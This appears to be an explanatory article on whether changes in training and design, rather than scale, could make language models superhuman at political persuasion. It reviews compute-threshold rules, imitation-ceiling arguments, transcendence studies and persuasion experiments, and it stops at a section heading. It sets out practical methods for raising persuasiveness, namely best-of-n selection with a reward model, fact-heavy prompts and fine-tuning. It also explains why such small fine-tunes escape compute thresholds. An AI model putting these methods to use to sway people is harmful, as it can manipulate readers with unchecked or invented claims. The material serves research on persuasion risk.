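# Can changes in model design and training, rather than scale, make language models superhuman at persuasion?

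## What would count as superhuman persuasion, and what as an architectural change?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly large language models, to change what people believe, prefer or do. A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of human writing. Because this training teaches the model to imitate human writing, some expect its persuasive writing to level off near the standard of the best human writers, at an "imitation ceiling". Others expect an increase in size alone to make models more persuasive. Some proposals aim to surpass the best human writers in other ways, such as a different training method, more computation before the model answers, or a different kind of network.

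How much warning anyone would get depends on whether scale or changes in design and training make models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) warns that if persuasiveness grows with size, the advantage goes to whoever controls the largest models, but if it comes from targeted training, far more people could have a highly persuasive model, even a small, freely available one that runs on a laptop.

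Existing rules suit the first case because they are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The United States executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. A model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of pieces of text it is trained on. Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, so it used about 3.6 × 10^25 operations and exceeds the European threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version used about 7 × 10^23, a fourteenth of that threshold. Training the smaller model further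 on a hundred million pieces of persuasive conversation would add roughly 5 × 10^18 operations, less than one part in a hundred thousand of its total, which is too small a change for a compute threshold to catch.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 models and found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen by as much as a factor of ten in a year. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that a small amount of extra training in reasoning raised the scores of OpenAI's models on a hard science test from 48% to 77%, while spending the same compute on more of the original training would have changed almost nothing. Developers can also spend compute after training, while the model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute-threshold rules, found none that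 attaches a duty to this use of compute. These examples concern reasoning and general benchmarks, so they don't show whether the same is true of persuasion.

### How a language model is made

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed it human writing and adjust its parameters to make the token the writer actually used more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and 0.7 if p was 0.5. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a great deal of knowledge and fluency. But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true or ever convinced a reader.

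The result is a "base model", which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

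Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of this further training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples the developers have chosen. For persuasion, these might be conversations after which people changed their minds. The model is therefore still learning to imitate existing text.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of being trained to match a fixed target. The whole response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to Lambert, fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards a given example, while learning from human feedback works on complete responses and shows the model what a better one looks like and what to avoid. In principle, training can therefore push a model towards text that nobody has written, though this doesn't establish how well it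 works for persuasion.

Asking people to score every attempt is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, usually a second language model, on recorded human reactions until it can predict the score people would give a new text. The reward model then replaces the human audience during training. Because its predictions are approximate, training hard against it can produce text that it scores higher than people would, a failure known as over-optimisation.

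A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce many different texts. Best-of-n selection uses this variation as an easy way to get better text without changing the writing model. The model writes n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reasoning systems instead use the extra computation to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

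### Four kinds of change

Most leading models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh which parts of the preceding text matter most for what comes next. The proposals for making models more persuasive fall into four kinds.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Parameters, training text and training compute, while the network's design and the training method stay the same | Pre-train the same network with ten times the compute |
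| Training loop | What the model learns from and what earns it a high score | Score messages by how far they move real readers, and adjust the model by the score |
| Computation at the time of writing | How much work goes into each text once training is over | Write 12 drafts and send the one that a reward model prefers |
| The network itself | How the model stores information, how it computes, or the order in which it produces text | Replace word-by-word writing with a network that drafts a whole passage and refines all of it together |

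Here an architectural change means a change in the network itself, which is only the last row of the table. Popular use tends to apply the word to everything below the first row, which is understandable because people who doubt that scale is enough often favour several of these changes at once. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, includes among the sceptics both those who blame the models' architecture and those who blame how the models learn.

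The distinction affects how much warning there would be. A new training loop can start from a model that anyone may download. Extra computation while a model writes may not require retraining that model, and it shows up in running costs. A new kind of network usually has to be pre-trained from scratch, so its compute would at least appear in the totals that regulators watch, although a more efficient design might stay under the threshold.

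Some proposals fit more than one row. Hackenburg and colleagues count best-of-n selection as post-training because they first trained a reward model on tens of thousands of conversations. But the selection itself doesn't change the model that writes the text, so it belongs with computation at the time of writing. Reasoning also needs that computation, but models learn to use it well through reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes an alternative to language models with two parts: a network that predicts compressed descriptions of the world instead of words, and a second system that learns by acting. Transformer treats these as two bets that can be made separately.

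Commercial models routinely combine these kinds of change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. So when this year's model persuades better than last year's, we can't tell from that alone which change was responsible.

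### Measuring persuasion

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two groups. One group reads a message in favour of a new tax, and the other, the control group, reads something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the message group averages 56, the persuasive effect is 6 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers may change for reasons unrelated to the message.

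The details differ between experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected three such ratings before a conversation and again after it, and averaged each set. They had the control group chat with an AI model about a neutral topic. The first set of ratings lets the analysis account for each person's starting position.

An average shift of 6 points may mean that everybody moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. Percentages can make the same result look larger. If one message has an effect of 9 points and another has an effect of 6, the difference is 3 points, but it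 can also be reported as "50%". A rating taken minutes after reading also doesn't show whether the change lasts or whether the person will act on it.

The measure does not capture how the change came about. Simon uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for bypassing that process through deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes honest argument that leads a person to truly endorse the new belief from influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice. A true statistic and an invented one that each move readers by 6 points have the same persuasive effect, and a training loop that scores only that effect will reward them equally. Any claim that a method raises persuasiveness therefore needs an accuracy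 figure as well.

### Superhuman compared with whom, and at what?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page. People have since used the phrase to mean very different things. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on an online forum, ranks persuasive ability from below that of an ordinary human, through that of a charismatic leader, to "arbitrary behavioural control", in which the right words or sounds could make a person do anything the body is capable of. It argues that the highest levels probably do not exist. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and a persuader with 500 words of text may be similarly limited,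 however intelligent it is.

A model can be superhuman in a useful sense without reaching the top of that ladder, but the claim needs a comparison group. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes three widely separated levels: the median person, the median professional at the relevant job, and the human peak. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman" for a system meaningfully better than the peak in several important dimensions. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used five classes of human persuader: random members of the public, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, elite competitive debaters, and the same debaters after coaching. Even within a class, beating the average member is easier than beating the best one.

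The task matters as much. Linch counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and the invention of new ideologies as persuasion, and includes deception. Experiments mostly test a much narrower task, in which a stranger argues about a policy in text. The text can be a static message, which the reader takes in without replying, or a conversation. A human can spend a week writing a static message, and the reader sees only the result. In conversation the persuader has to find the right fact and type it while the other person waits, which favours a machine.

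The last choice is whether to test the model as people would actually use it or to hold it to human limits. Without those limits, a model writes replies several times as long as a debater's and delivers them almost at once. A length-matched comparison removes these differences. Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of their AI to an average of about 51 words a message and a delay of about 92 seconds, figures based on the debaters' own. Both tests are fair, but they measure different things. The test as deployed shows what a campaign would gain by using the model. The length-matched test shows whether the model persuades more per word than a person does, which is where an imitation ceiling would probably limit it. Models already out-persuade expert humans in text conversation when they write at full length and speed, so the open question is mainly whether any change in design or training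 can enable a model to write a message that moves readers further than the best human writer could in the same number of words.

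## Does learning from human text cap a model at human level?

Learning from human text might cap a model at human level because pre-training penalizes the model for giving low probability to the words people wrote. Suppose a speechwriter ended a good speech weakly, and the model could have written a stronger ending. Pre-training would still push the model towards the weak ending, because putting probability on the stronger one would raise its penalty. The training text also has no examples from a persuader better than every human, because people wrote it.

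Cotton-Barratt (2023) argues in *On the future of language models* that language models' progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance, because they get their human-like abilities by emulating human output. This contradicts a common forecast that AI will soon pass human level in any field where it gets close, as chess programs did, because human level isn't a natural stopping point. On this argument, it would be a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, into the far superhuman range. The exception is abilities that belong to the learning process itself, such as finding patterns in data. Knowledge of the law and skill at strategic advice come from the text, and skill at persuasive writing probably comes mostly from it too.

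Even on this view, the ceiling applies only to models that do nothing but imitate. Cotton-Barratt says a model could pass it through further training against a measure of success, or with software around the model that gives it time to plan and reconsider. Persuasion is one of the essay's examples, and Cotton-Barratt expects training on audience reactions to work fairly well, fairly soon, where developers have plenty of that data.

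A comment beneath *On the future of language models* attributes the limit to the training data. The same transformer, trained on readings from a weather station, would learn to predict them with an accuracy that has little to do with how well people predict them. If that is right, a different kind of network would not remove the limit by itself, because a new network trained on the same human text would still imitate the same people.

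### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that a model in pre-training has a harder task than the people whose text it predicts. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict the second and third numbers from the first, a model has to factor 8,633, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing up an experiment copies the result from a notebook, but the model has to infer it. An author may revise a paragraph for days, while the model has to predict each word in a single pass through the network.

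The same holds for persuasion. Online arguments often come with replies, some of which concede the point, and a writer can make an argument without knowing how readers will respond. A model predicts those replies better if it has learned which arguments persuade people, so pre-training pushes it somewhat toward learning more about readers than any one writer knows.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s but did not discover the laws that govern them. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would score better if it worked out those laws, so it would not be limited by what Brahe knew.

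This refutes the claim that imitation can never lead beyond human ability, but it is much weaker evidence that imitation will. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, critics accept that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but point out that what a perfect score would require doesn't show what a particular network, with limited size and training, will achieve. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes something similar in a note, citing studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's laws, even though they had the data and the training objective rewarded learning them.

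A model can also learn more than its answers show. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares two prompts about Venus. One is the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" The other is the start of a record of where observers saw Venus on that date. If the model has learned to predict the planet's motion better than any astronomer, it should complete the record with the true position, because the observer would have written that down. It should answer the question with the position a human would give, because it is predicting a human's answer. By the same logic, if a base model with a superhuman grasp of readers were asked for a persuasive essay, it would write the essay a person would have written. Its extra knowledge might only show when it predicted how readers would respond.

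One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called the question "academic" by 2024, since developers now add reinforcement learning and machine-written training text. Bowman (2023) had already stated as fact, in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, that human performance is not an upper bound for these models. Cunningham reports Bowman's two reasons, which are that models train on far more text than any person reads and that many also get reinforcement learning. The second reason involves training that goes beyond imitation. Whether imitation alone caps a model at human level still matters for persuasion, because the answer determines how much the other methods have to add.

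### When an imitator beats its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the dispute into something they could prove and test. They consider k sources, which they call experts. Given a prompt x, source i produces answer y with probability f_i(y|x), and a reward r(x, y) scores the answer. R(f) is the expected reward, averaged over the test prompts and over the answers that f gives to them. A model f̂ trained to imitate the sources achieves transcendence if

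R(f̂) > max R(f_i), with the maximum taken over all k sources.

The model has to beat the best source, not just the average one. For persuasion, x could be a topic and a reader, y a message, and r the number of points the message moves the reader.

The paper's first result is a theorem that establishes the imitation ceiling. If every source answers the same prompts equally often, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the sources' expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. For example, a model that perfectly imitates three writers whose messages move readers by 4, 5 and 9 points would move readers by 6.

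The theorem depends on its assumptions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around it into skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Denoising works by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable option, which amounts to a majority vote among the sources it learned from. For example, if three sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A model that imitates all three is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 78.4% of the time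 near 0. With five such sources, its accuracy near 0 would be 83.7%.

The vote doesn't always help. If the three sources copied their answers from one textbook, they would make the same mistakes, and the vote would still be right 70% of the time. If they answered independently but each was right only 40% of the time, the vote would be right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any of them alone.

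Zhang and colleagues tested denoising on chess. They trained small, 50-million-parameter transformers on games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves and results but never the rules, the board or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions where a weak player might blunder.

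The failure at 1500 is more relevant to persuasion than the successes are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 behaves like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, so averaging many of them removes the mistakes. But a 1500 player does not behave like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves varied less. Averaging may therefore stop helping as the sources improve, and a model must beat the best sources to be superhuman at persuasion. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

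Abreu and colleagues used an artificial world of facts about invented people, places and things, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. They created simulated sources with different knowledge, generated paragraphs from each, and fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on the results. In the denoising test, each source was right about a random share of the facts and wrong about the rest. With 100 sources that each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Unlike the yes-or-no example, these questions had many possible wrong answers. About 20 sources agreed on the true answer to each question, while the other 80 were spread over many false ones, so the true answer was still the most common. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%.

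Selection works even when most people share a misconception, if those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two fields. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples in proportion to that text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. If both write equally about everything, the model scores 60%, and if each writes mostly about the other's field, it does worse than either. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two sources, which is that the source that writes more on a prompt must, on average across prompts, also answer it better. In their experiment, a model trained on enough sources reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.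 Accuracy fell as the sources wrote more about things they didn't know.

In generalisation, no single source has the answer, so the model has to combine facts from several. For example, one source might give the town where a woman was born and another the country that town is in, and the model has to name her country of birth. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, of a billion parameters, and gave it 80,000 worked combinations in which a single source had both facts. It scored 34% on questions that required combining facts from different sources, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Varying the phrasing in the training text raised the score to 37%, and having the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Early trials suggested that a bigger model would help only a little, so extra computation while writing looked more useful here than scale.

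### Do these routes lead to better persuasion?

Denoising looks the least promising. It works when good answers are common and errors vary from writer to writer, but writers don't converge on the most persuasive argument as they might on a correct fact. Suppose ten writers argue for the same tax. Six use a familiar argument that moves readers by 4 points, three use one that moves them by 5, and one uses an argument that moves them by 9. A model that samples from all ten in proportion averages 4.8 points. At low temperature it uses the familiar argument every time and gets 4, which is worse than the average. Real models choose tokens rather than whole arguments, but low temperature pushes them towards common choices in a similar way.

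A model could still gain an advantage by avoiding blunders. A tired campaigner may misremember a figure or lose patience with a stubborn listener, and one such mistake can spoil a whole conversation. The advantage should be greatest in live exchanges and smallest for static messages that a skilled writer has had time to correct.

Selection has more to offer, at least for information. No lobbyist knows the economics of a tax, its effects on health and its history in forty countries as well as the specialists in each subject do. A model can draw on all those specialists, which helps it supply more facts and gives it more to choose from when it has room for only one. Skill at persuading is harder to select for, because most text carries no record of whether it changed anyone's mind, and much political writing is for people who already agree. A prompt can ask for the style of a famous speechwriter,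 but reputation is only a rough guide to how well someone persuades. Cunningham also notes that selection fails where the people who talk most know least. The likely cases Cunningham gives, partisan politics and conspiracy theories, are among the subjects on which people most want to persuade each other.

Generalisation could in principle combine one person's knowledge with another's technique, such as an actuary's figures with a novelist's sense of when to reveal them. Language models already combine style and subject easily; Cunningham mentions Shakespearean sonnets about a particular television episode. Neither the chess nor the knowledge experiments measured whether such combinations persuade better than the best human message. Both had a fixed standard of success, a won game or a correct fact. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a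 model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. A persuasive technique that no writer has used would be an example.

How much this matters depends on which humans the model has to beat. Cunningham defines four standards for a machine that answers questions. The weakest requires its error to be no larger than the average person's. The others require it to match, in increasing order of difficulty, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, and whoever gives the best answer to each question. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three by reducing noise and combining expertise. The last requires more, such as interpolating between people's answers or starting from better assumptions about how the world works. The test for a static message comes close to this last standard, because the human side can choose its best writer for each topic.

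Cunningham's other suggestion is the most relevant to persuasion. People can often recognise a persuasive text that they could not have written. In Cunningham's simplified model, a text is a list of features, each present or absent, and its persuasiveness is a weighted sum of them. Readers' reactions reflect the true weights, but a writer has only a conscious and partly mistaken idea of them. A computer that learned the weights from enough reactions could search for the combination with the highest total. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, far more than any writer could try. Real persuasion is surely more complicated than a weighted sum, and errors in the learned weights would mislead the search. But the proposal shows how a computer might produce a better-than-human message, because people's reactions contain information that their writing lacks. Using that information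 takes a new training loop or a search guided by a reward model, much as reinforcement learning in mathematics uses checked answers.

### A test from literary writing

Literary writing offers a partial test of how far imitation alone can go. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that writers and models produced in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the new passage's content, and had no time limit. In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of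 each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the test was based on. This was supervised fine-tuning, which still trained the model only to imitate.

Judges then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert judges, never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. When the models had only instructions, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, which means that they chose the AI passage roughly a quarter of the time. General readers already leaned towards the AI on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI:

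| Judges | Chose the fine-tuned AI for quality | Chose it for closeness to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 70% | 80% |

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on. Fine-tuning also removed many of the signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among expert judges, cliché density explained about 16% of the penalty for detectable AI text before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. A model's usual prose is therefore a poor guide to the best writing it can imitate, and a small change in training can close much of the gap without increasing scale.

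The study doesn't show transcendence, however, because nobody asked the judges whether the model wrote better than the famous authors it learned from, such as Han Kang. The judges instead compared it with less established writers who imitated those authors from 20 samples. The judges of style saw the author's original passage for reference, but the judges of quality saw only the two imitations. A model that wrote nearly as well as its source, but better than the other imitators, would produce the same results. The results for the fine-tuned model also rest on only 30 AI passages, one for each author, and the researchers paired each with three human passages.

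Chakrabarty and colleagues measured preference, not persuasion. A reader may admire a passage without changing any opinion, and a plain paragraph with one surprising fact may change more minds than a beautiful one. The judges' reasons suggest that the audience matters too. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found that expert judges wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives, while lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect. Persuaders usually write for lay readers. Lay readers also agreed very little with one another about quality, so a 70% majority preference covers a wide range of tastes.

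Copying good examples may also work better for style than for persuasion. An author's style is present in every sentence, so a model that learns to predict the sentences learns the style. But whether a message persuades someone depends partly on who reads it. This may be partly why Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear gain from training models to copy conversations that had persuaded people.

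## How much persuasion does scaling buy, compared with other changes?

The first measurements seemed to show that larger models were more persuasive. In 2024 Anthropic compared arguments by its Claude models with arguments by people. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic found that persuasiveness rose within model families as the models became more capable. But the newer Claude models were also trained differently, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of size.

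*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) isolated size more carefully by fine-tuning 22 open models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. The study also included two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, 720 in all. The researchers then randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one message by a model, one by a person, or none.

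A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Between a model with N₁ parameters and one with N₂, the fitted gain was

1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁) points,

which comes to 0.9 points for a doubling and 2.9 for a tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase costs far more than the last. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion takes 9 billion more, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion takes 90 billion more for the same 2.9 points. In direct comparisons, a model with only 7 billion parameters, Qwen1.5-7B, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model significantly beat the human messages, which an earlier experiment had already shown to be persuasive.

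How much more persuasive a still larger model would be depends on the shape of the curve, and the data are only weak evidence for one shape over another. Extending the formula above from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion would add 5.8 points, while a log-logistic curve, which flattens towards a ceiling, would add only 1.25. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result, the log-logistic curve did slightly better, with an average error of 1.40 against 1.47 for the formula. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The data therefore support diminishing returns well across the sizes tested, but a ceiling just above those sizes is only a plausible guess.

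Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for what the larger models did better. A crude three-point score predicted how persuasive a model was, while length, readability and the share of moral or emotional words did not. Each message got one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, and both commercial models had perfect scores. Once the analysis held this score constant, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

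This suggests that scale helped mainly by enabling models to write coherent arguments. Leading models can already do that, so they can't gain more persuasiveness this way. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers couldn't assign coherence at random, and larger models may have improved in ways that this simple score misses. The models also hadn't been trained to persuade.

### Scale in conversation

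Larger models might have a bigger advantage in conversation, where a model has to answer objections and find new facts on the spot. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the study with several universities and announced its publication in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The participants were 42,357 UK adults, and the usual figure of 76,977 counts some of them more than once. Their conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

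To measure the effect of scale, the researchers used 17 models without any special training in persuasion. The smallest was trained with about 7 × 10²¹ operations and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. The researchers gave most of the open models the same training for general conversation. The commercial models had already received further training from their developers, which is secret and differs between companies.

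| Models | Gain for ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical conversation training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The open models give the clearest test of scale, and among them it clearly helped. Among the other models there was no reliable trend. Scale may still help them, because the interval for that trend includes a gain as large as the one for open models, but differences in training were large enough to hide any effect of size. For example, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.76 points, while GPT-4.5, with an estimated five times the compute, moved them by 10.51, and Grok-3, with an estimated twelve times, by 9.05.

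AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* nevertheless describes persuasiveness as increasing with scale for commercial models too. The fitted line slopes upwards, but the data are also consistent with a flat line.

Results from later models don't settle whether scale or other changes add more persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Each figure is uncertain by several points, but the order was the same on both issues, immigration and the minimum wage. These figures are changes in the share of people, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

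Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their ranking doesn't fit this conclusion well, because Grok 4 came last even though xAI reported at its release that it scored about twice as high on a broad expert-level exam as OpenAI's o3, which was released three months earlier. The experiments also didn't compare models by training compute, so they can't show whether the slope of 1.59 still holds.

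### Copying success and selecting for it

In the second *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held model size fixed and changed the training. They tested two training methods, separately and together, on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a conversation's success depends partly on the listener, so selecting successful conversations partly selects for people who were easy to persuade. The examples also came from other language models, and there may have been little to learn from some of those models.

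Dalmiere and colleagues did find a benefit from training a model to copy existing arguments. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. In a test where 835 people read texts on ten issues, the fine-tuned model changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model did before fine-tuning. They then trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, which added only 0.03 standard deviations.

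The two results may be compatible because the models started with different abilities. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained theirs on text from conspiracy websites, so training on ordinary persuasive arguments could improve it a lot, while the *Levers* models were already competent at conversation. If imitation raises a model only to the level of its examples, it should help the first kind of model more. The smaller study also needs some caution because it found GPT-4's texts no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other experiments.

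The second method in *Levers* was best-of-n selection. The model wrote 12 drafts of each reply, and a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on 56,283 conversations, picked the best one. Selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, and it worked about as well with or without the fine-tuning.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the effect for Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B used about fifty times as much training compute as the 8B model. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, that extra compute should add about 3.1 points, roughly the same gain as the 8B model got from selection.

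The small model could write the 12 drafts on a laptop, but the judge that chose among them was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a leading commercial model that runs on OpenAI's computers. The result therefore doesn't quite amount to a highly persuasive model on a laptop. Anyone without access to such a judge would need to train a substitute, and a weaker one might choose less well.

Selection helped the commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, where each model wrote 20 drafts. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write more consistent replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. They also compared only drafts written under the same instructions, and letting the judge choose between, say, a story and a list of facts might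 have produced larger gains.

### Instructions, personal details and dialogue

Changing a model's prompt, the written instruction it receives before it starts, takes almost no work. The *Levers* experiments randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most successful prompt told it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this result applies to the techniques as language models use them. People may use them better.

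The advantage of facts may not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The right prompt seems to depend on what the developer has already trained the model to do.

Telling the model about the listener made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in the prompt, in fine-tuning and in the reward model. All three methods used the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and the two training-based methods also used facts such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1. A profile may add little because the model can pick up the same information from what the person types.

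That explanation wouldn't apply to static messages, but tailoring them did little either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for individual readers and found them not significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

Dialogue made a larger difference in *Levers*. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no clear gain from either interaction or tailoring.

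### What the gains are worth in compute

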